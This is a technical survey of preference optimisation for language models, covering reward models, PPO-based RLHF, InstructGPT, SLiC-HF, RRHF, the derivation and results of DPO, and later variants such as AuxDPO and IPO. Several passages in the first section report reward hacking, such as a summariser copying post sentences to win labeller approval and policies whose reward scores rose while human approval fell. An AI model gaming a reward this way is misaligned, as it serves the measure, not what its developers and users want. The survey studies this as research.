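# Preference optimisation for language models: direct losses, their comparison, and methods that model user intent

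## How models were trained on human comparisons before 2023

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. The data consist of preference pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt, which a judge (usually a paid annotator, sometimes another model) has labelled as chosen and rejected. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from the internet and, usually, to imitate good answers. Until 2023, the standard method had two extra stages. Developers trained a separate model to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model against those scores. Direct losses, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, replace both stages with a single training step, and dozens of variants have followed. Some researchers have also asked whether the prompt's wording is enough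 to judge an answer, or whether training should represent the user's intent separately. Both lines of work take most of their notation and several of their assumptions from the older method.

### Imitation and its limits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token in view of the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. That is the definition from which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

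$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, the usual name for the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and a log-probability of about −2.41. No term in the sum can be positive, so long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones regardless of quality, which is a problem for any loss that compares answers of different lengths.

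Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers that people have written to a set of prompts, by raising the log-probability of those answers. But likelihood is only a rough measure of quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that the imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the less likely of two synonyms. It also trains the model to reproduce poor examples along with good ones. And the model learns from text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

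Comparisons avoid some of these problems. People can often recognise a good result without being able to produce one, which motivated *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts SFT, which teaches the next token of one particular answer, with preference training, which works on whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid.

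Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to score answers out of ten. Even careful labellers used the scale differently, and their scores drifted during training as they got used to the model's changing output. Labellers found it easier to be consistent when choosing the best of several answers.

In summarisation, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. However, the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of their advantage over SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. They also couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations, so the SFT models learned only from Reddit users' own summaries. The experiment therefore shows that training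 on comparisons works better than imitating mediocre summaries, but it didn't test imitation of better ones.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison contains no number, and reinforcement learning needs one. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

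$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The subscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and the rejected answer (winner and loser), and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. Similarly, the gap in Elo points between two chess players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

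Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO uses this property. The model also makes strong assumptions about people. It puts all answers to a prompt on one scale, so if two users type the same words but want opposite things, it can represent their disagreement only as a small difference in scores. It also assumes that raters make almost no errors when one answer is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues thought their raters might slip on any question, however easy, so they built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

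The reward model is a neural network fitted to produce these scores. Typically it is a copy of the language model whose last layer has made way for one that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The pull on the scores is strongest for pairs in the wrong order and fades as the margin grows.

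Ouyang, Wu and colleagues sped up the collection of comparison pairs for OpenAI's InstructGPT models by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. In cross-validation, their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6%. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which left little room for a better predictor.

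However, a reward model can predict labellers' choices accurately without measuring the quality of the output. In the 2019 summarisation experiments, labellers preferred the trained model's output to the human reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues found that the model was mostly copying, with 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries taken whole from the post. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and a hurried labeller can quickly check that a sentence was copied. The reward model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers intended.

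### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, the aim is a policy whose answers score highly without straying far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of answers sampled from the policy. The second involves the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution is from the reference model's. It is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. In practice, developers subtract beta times the log-ratio from each answer's reward, which is equivalent on average. Beta sets the weight of the KL divergence relative to the average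 score, and was 0.02 for InstructGPT.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has seen. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training policies with progressively weaker penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while human approval fell, and eventually the scores were inversely related to human preference. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty on a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced cheerful but incoherent text. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy that always gives the same answer is far from a reference model that spreads its probability widely.

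This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues wrote down:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then normalises the results. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the better answer becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with beta at 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with beta at 0.1. Nobody can compute this policy directly, because normalising its probabilities requires summing over every possible answer. In 2019 the formula was used only to measure how close reinforcement learning had come to the optimum, but DPO starts its derivation from it.

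### What reinforcement learning costs

The expected reward is an average over answers that the policy generates, so a fixed set of examples is not enough. Models were usually trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, roughly, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more likely and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely. The updated policy then generates a new batch. Too large an update can ruin the policy, so the objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) removes any incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction from its old value. For InstructGPT, that fraction was 20% in either direction.

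To judge whether an answer is better than expected, PPO needs an estimate of the expected reward. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in practice this comes from another network, the value function. For language, the value function has to predict from a half-written answer how good the finished one will be. PPO therefore uses four models: the policy, the value function, the reward model and the reference model. In the summarisation work, all four were the same size. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) estimates that holding them in memory takes four times the space of the policy alone. Sampling is also a burden because each batch has to wait for the previous update, so developers can't generate all the answers in advance and in parallel.

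The compute used for reinforcement learning varied between models. The 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. For the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, Ouyang and colleagues reported 60 petaflop/s-days (each is a day's computation at a thousand trillion operations per second), against 4.9 for SFT. That is twelve times as much, but less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, the model on which InstructGPT was built. They also kept the reward model and value function at 6 billion parameters, so memory use grew by much less than a factor of four. Compute was therefore not the main obstacle for an organisation that had already trained GPT-3. The complexity probably deterred more people, because PPO has many settings to tune and getting it to work took specialised experience.

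### InstructGPT and the absent user

InstructGPT applied this sequence (SFT, reward model, PPO) to general requests instead of a single task. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as following an instruction, and implicit ones, such as not wanting to be misled. The prompts came mostly from customers experimenting with OpenAI's models through a web interface, and about 40 contractors made the judgements.

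The labellers had to work out what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, since they couldn't see what the customer was working on or ask questions. Some prompts stated the task, while others only implied it, such as by giving the first line of a story. The instructions asked labellers to infer the prompt writer's intent, to favour answers to the question the customer meant to ask even if it was badly worded, and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. Labellers marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller's reading might differ from what the user intended, and later researchers have tried to model this gap explicitly.

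Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. Both groups were reading strangers' prompts, so the 85% measures how well the model served the request as a third party understood it. The experiment could not check this against the judgement of the customers themselves. The reward $r(x,y)$ also depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it has no input for anything the user wanted but left out.

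### Ranked answers without reinforcement learning

In spring 2023 two groups showed that much of this process could be skipped by training the policy directly on ranked answers, using the policy's own log-probabilities as the scores.

The loss in SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi(y_{\mathrm{target}} \mid x)$$

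The first part of the loss pushes the chosen answer's log-probability above the rejected one's and becomes zero once the gap reaches $\delta$. The second part is SFT on a target answer, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the policy near its starting point without storing a reference model in memory. One version trains directly on existing human comparisons. The other samples answers from the SFT model before training and ranks them with a separate model.

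Zhao and colleagues used the Reddit data from the earlier summarisation work and measured win rates, the share of posts on which a judge (here an 11-billion-parameter ranking model) preferred the policy's summary to the human reference. SFT alone scored 45%. Training further on only the chosen summaries raised that to 52%, while the SLiC-HF loss on the same human comparisons reached 83%, so the rejected summaries evidently helped a great deal. Some of the gain may come from length, because the average summary grew from 24 words to 41, and in the version without fresh samples summaries kept growing as training continued. Sampling and ranking fresh summaries gave 86% and converged, but in that case the judge was the same model that had ranked the training pairs.

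Human raters compared summaries from SLiC-HF with summaries from the older PPO model. They preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when a pairwise ranking model had supplied its training pairs. When an ordinary reward model had supplied them, raters preferred SLiC-HF 56% of the time, which was not statistically significant. After adjustment for length, the two methods were about equal. The test was also not like-for-like, because the PPO summaries came from a different, larger model that OpenAI had trained three years earlier.

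*RRHF* (rank responses to align human feedback; Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scores each answer by its log-probability divided by its number of tokens, which removes the automatic penalty on long answers. It ranks several answers per prompt instead of two and requires only that better answers score higher, by any amount. The loss also includes an SFT term on the best answer. The answers can come from any source, including other models and human writers, and training needs one or two models in memory, whereas PPO needs four.

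On a public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the main version of RRHF had the same average reward as PPO (−1.03), and a version with a different sampling method did slightly better (−0.96). Human raters preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. A much simpler procedure, sampling four answers from the untrained model and keeping the best, had a similar average reward (−0.97). Yuan and colleagues concluded that RRHF in effect teaches a model to produce on its first attempt an answer as good as the best of several. If so, its results would depend heavily on the quality of the answers it ranks.

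Neither loss follows from the KL-penalised objective. Both put answers in the right order, but $\delta$ and $\lambda$ have no counterpart in the Bradley–Terry model of how people choose, and good values have to be found by trial and error. DPO appeared in the same month as SLiC-HF, with a loss derived from the KL-penalised objective.

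## Direct preference optimisation: derivation and first results (2023)

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the formula for the best policy, which Ziegler and colleagues had already written down, and solves it for the reward. Any reward can then be written in terms of a policy, so fitting a reward to comparisons also trains the policy. The resulting loss resembles those of SLiC-HF and RRHF, but it follows from the KL-penalised objective and the Bradley–Terry model.

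### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt $x$, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r = \beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

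If the denominator were a probability distribution, this expectation would be a KL divergence and the best policy would be easy to identify. But the denominator doesn't sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

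With this definition the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^{*}$.

The sum $Z(x)$ is what makes this formula impossible to compute directly. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by taking logarithms and rearranging for the reward:

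$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum is still there, but it now adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

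This equation links people's choices to the optimal policy without mentioning a reward. The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in its place (theta stands for the model's parameters) and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

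Here $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio. The formula is the reward model's loss from the older method, with beta times the log-ratio in place of the reward. Developers can minimise it by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed dataset, without sampling answers during training. The same substitution works for rankings of more than two answers.

### The implicit reward

The policy's implicit reward is $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defines it as the reward for which the policy is already optimal. This is what the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", means.

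Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards this way doesn't exclude any that matter. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so they are interchangeable here. Among all the rewards interchangeable with a given one, exactly one has the form of beta times a log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. It also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, though a real model can represent only some distributions.

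### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Descending this gradient raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. The factor in front, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, weights each pair by 1 minus the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded choice. This weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, one half when it is equal for both answers, and close to 0 when it is much higher for the chosen answer.

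Take a pair in which the chosen answer is twice as long as the rejected one, with beta at 0.1:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 40 | −50 | −52 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | 20 | −31 | −30 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.3, which is also the logit (the input to the logistic function). The modelled probability that people prefer the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$, and the weight is 0.426. When training began, the policy was identical to the reference model, so for every pair both log-ratios were 0, the loss was 0.693 and the weight was 0.5, however good or bad the reference model was. If the two log-ratios had moved the wrong way, to −1 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, the weight would have risen to 0.574. The weight changes slowly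 because beta is small. Even a gap of 30 between the log-ratios produces a margin of only 3, at which the weight is 0.047.

The weight depends on how the implicit reward orders the pair, which can differ from how the probabilities order it. In the example, the policy gives the rejected answer about 180 million times the probability of the chosen one (a difference of 19 in log-probability). DPO still treats the pair as correctly ordered, because the reference model favoured the rejected answer by a larger difference of 22.

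The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient everywhere except in the weight. Without the weight, the update would keep raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected answer's at full strength indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried this simpler method, known as unlikelihood training, on summarisation, and the model produced long strings of the word "when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so DPO uses the weight to reduce the push against rejected answers once they are unlikely enough.

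Beta determines how far the policy must move from the reference model to represent a preference of a given strength. If 73% of people prefer the chosen answer, the margin should be 1, which requires a gap of 10 between the log-ratios when beta is 0.1 but only 2 when beta is 0.5. A higher beta therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Lambert notes that choosing beta fixes this trade-off in advance, whereas reinforcement learning updates the policy using fresh batches of answers.

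DPO also needs far fewer computing resources than PPO. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and then keep only the policy in memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by 50% compared with running both models together. The loss is also simple to implement, taking about four lines of code.

### The first experiments

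Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They set beta to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation, where they did little to tune it.

In the sentiment task, a model receives the first few words of a film review and has to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the experiment could measure directly how well each method solved the KL-penalised objective. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label the six possible pairs in each set. They then did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, and compared the average reward at each level of KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level. It even outperformed a version of PPO that received the classifier's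 scores directly and so avoided the errors a learned reward model can introduce.

DPO and PPO share an objective, so that result suggests that PPO optimised it poorly, at least in the two implementations tested. However, the labels were less noisy than human ones because the continuation with the higher classifier score was always chosen, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model people sometimes pick the worse answer.

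The summarisation task used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' work. DPO and PPO both started from the same version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, after SFT on human-written summaries. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human reference summaries. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Further SFT on only the chosen summaries made no significant difference. DPO also had a higher peak win rate than sampling many summaries from the SFT model and keeping the one that a reward model scores highest.

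A four-point lead is small enough for the choice of judge to matter. Rafailov and colleagues therefore asked people to compare DPO's summaries with PPO's, and had GPT-4 make the same comparison with two prompts. People preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time, putting PPO ahead, when the prompt asked simply which summary covered the important points better. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 tended to favour longer, more repetitive summaries. The main results use the concise prompt, which agreed with people on 67% of these comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). The human comparison had 272 responses, which implies a margin of error of about six percentage points, so DPO probably had an advantage, though perhaps a slight one.

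DPO also kept its lead over PPO when the two policies summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time, again at temperature 0.

For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant, each ending in two alternative replies, one of them marked as preferred by a human. No suitable SFT model existed, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B to imitate the preferred replies and used it as the reference model. DPO's derivation assumes that the replies came from the reference model, and this step brings that model closer to their actual source. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' replies with the preferred ones. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies won more than half the time, and it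 did at least as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the best.

The third experiment did not properly test DPO against PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same conversations, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used the best-of-128 procedure as a rough substitute for PPO. The paper's comparison with PPO therefore relies on the sentiment and summarisation experiments, and several later tests have favoured reinforcement learning.

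DPO probably owed its popularity more to its simplicity than to these margins. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were struggling to build open versions of the reinforcement-learning method, and that most open chat models had received only SFT. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until the autumn, in models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

Developers still use DPO, often as a final training stage. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to complete tasks with software tools, using SFT and then DPO. To create preference pairs, they returned the software to an earlier state, tried different actions from there, and used a program to check which ones led to success. On τ²-bench, a test of tool use, SFT raised the score from 52.4 to 85.1 and DPO raised it to 88.2. On two other benchmarks, DPO added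 2.2 and 3.4 points, again after much larger gains from SFT.

### What the equivalence assumes

In theory, minimising the DPO loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-penalised objective exactly. This equivalence depends on unlimited data and three other assumptions.

DPO's derivation relies on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry model. Standard reward modelling relies on this too, so both methods are affected when it doesn't hold, though not always equally. For instance, if people always prefer one answer to another, minimising the DPO loss increases the margin between them without limit.

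The comparison data must also cover the answers that the policy might give. The DPO loss contains log-ratios only for answers in the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning estimates the KL penalty on the policy's own samples and so discourages drift towards anything the policy actually produces. In the worked example, the two answers together have less than one ten-trillionth of the policy's probability, and the loss for that pair does not depend on how the rest is distributed. The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

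Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a further condition: the optimal policy must give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They show that the condition fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly. The worked pair is an example. If 73% of people prefer the chosen answer, the reward margin is 1, and with beta at 0.1 the optimal policy shifts the difference in log-probability by 10, from −22 to −12, so the rejected answer remains far more likely. The optimal policy would favour the chosen answer only if more than 90% of people did.

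With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, the DPO loss is also lowest at a difference of −12, so DPO and reinforcement learning still agree in such cases. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives here. Both methods reward improvement over the reference model, and neither guarantees that the chosen answer will end up more likely than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also leave the rejected answer ahead, but regard this as the correct balance between reward and the KL penalty.

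They also warn that DPO's weight shrinks as the policy improves, so training may stall before the chosen answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. In the example, the weight would fall from 0.5 at the start to 0.1 when the two answers became equally likely, which would slow training but not stop it. It's also unclear whether training should aim for this order when the answers differ in length. The chosen answer in the example has twice as many tokens, and it is already more likely per token (−1.25 against −1.55).

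### When the policy cannot express the optimum

The remaining assumption is that some setting of the model's parameters produces the optimal policy. The derivation treats the probability of every answer to every prompt as if it could be adjusted separately, but in a real model, changing a parameter to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO does under this restriction.

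A model with fewer parameters than there are possible answers can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO settles on the closest available one:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,P_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards that the model can express, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $P_r$ is the probability of a preference under reward $r$. The KL divergence measures how badly the model predicts people's choices between two answers, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is how many times the dataset compares those answers. When the model can match the true reward, every term is zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others, and the counts determine which errors remain. Statisticians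 call an estimator misspecified when no setting of its parameters fits the process that generated the data.

Gopalan and colleagues constructed a small example in which this goes badly wrong. One prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. $\theta$ starts at 0, so each answer has a probability of one third. Any change to $\theta$ that makes A more likely makes B less likely.

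Suppose almost all comparisons are between A and C. People usually prefer A, so DPO increases $\theta$. With beta at 1, A rises to about 67% and C falls to 24%, while B, the best answer, falls to 9%. The average reward drops from 1 to 0.85, so training on accurate preferences has made the policy worse. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and raised B to about 51%. Solving the KL-penalised objective for the same one-parameter policy, using the true rewards, raises B to about 66%. That result doesn't depend on which pairs people compared, because a separate reward model can learn all three scores before the policy is fitted to them.

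The example assumes unlimited Bradley–Terry data and perfect optimisation, and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. So the failure can't come from noise, a shortage of data, a poor optimiser or a reference model that gives some answers too little probability. It is harder to judge how often large models fail this way, because they have billions of parameters instead of one, but also vastly more possible answers than parameters.

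Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each answer in the dataset an extra trainable number, $\delta$, and adds the difference between the two to the margin:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big)$$

These offsets can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting that part no longer distorts the policy. A penalty restricts the offsets to reward changes that would leave the result of reinforcement learning roughly the same. Without the penalty, the offsets could account for all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. Developers discard the offsets after training.

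Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to chemistry. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%, while two other variants of DPO reached about 32% and 33%. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. In tests with smaller models, AuxDPO also did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small add-on to it was trainable, which is where the theory predicts the most misspecification. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because offsets for individual answers could also help by absorbing mislabelled pairs.

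Reinforcement learning, the older method, has a corresponding weakness because it relies on a separate reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it with DPO, assuming unlimited data but allowing the policy, the reward model or both to be too limited. If only the policy is too limited, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't use that model. InstructGPT may have been closer to this second case, since its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. If both are limited in exactly the same way, the two methods do equally well. If they are limited in different ways, the result depends on whether the explicit reward model or DPO's implicit reward is better.

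Shi and colleagues found another difference when data are limited, even if both models can express the right answer. They constructed a task with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model trained to use few features can reduce it to about $k \log d / n$. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these differ roughly a hundredfold, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the reward's simple structure in the same way, because training through the policy distorts it. The advantage depends on training the reward model to use few features, which the standard Bradley–Terry loss does not do.

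## Losses for certain, noisy or unpaired preferences (2023–2024)

DPO fits the policy to the share of people who prefer one answer to another, but preference datasets usually record only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) argued that the KL penalty then fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that always wins must score infinitely higher than its rival. The margin is beta times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so the gap must also be infinite, however large beta is. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing answer a probability of zero, even if the reference model gave it a high probability.

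Collecting too few judgements can have the same effect as real unanimity. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen people will all favour it about half the time.

### A reward with an upper limit

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the way the standard objective values a win. They wrote down a more general objective, Ψ-PO (psi preference optimisation):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

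Here $p^*$ is the true chance that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, $\mu$ is the source of the answers in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, so this is the objective behind DPO and reinforcement learning. But this $\Psi$ puts a very high value on near-certainty and has no upper limit. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, more than the 2.20 added by raising it from 50% to 90%.

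Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. An answer's reward is then its average chance of beating an answer from the dataset's source, $g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}[p^*(y \succ y')]$. By the same formula as before, the best policy has a log-ratio gap of $(g(y_1) - g(y_2))/\beta$ between two answers. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, this gap can't exceed $1/\beta$, whether or not the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

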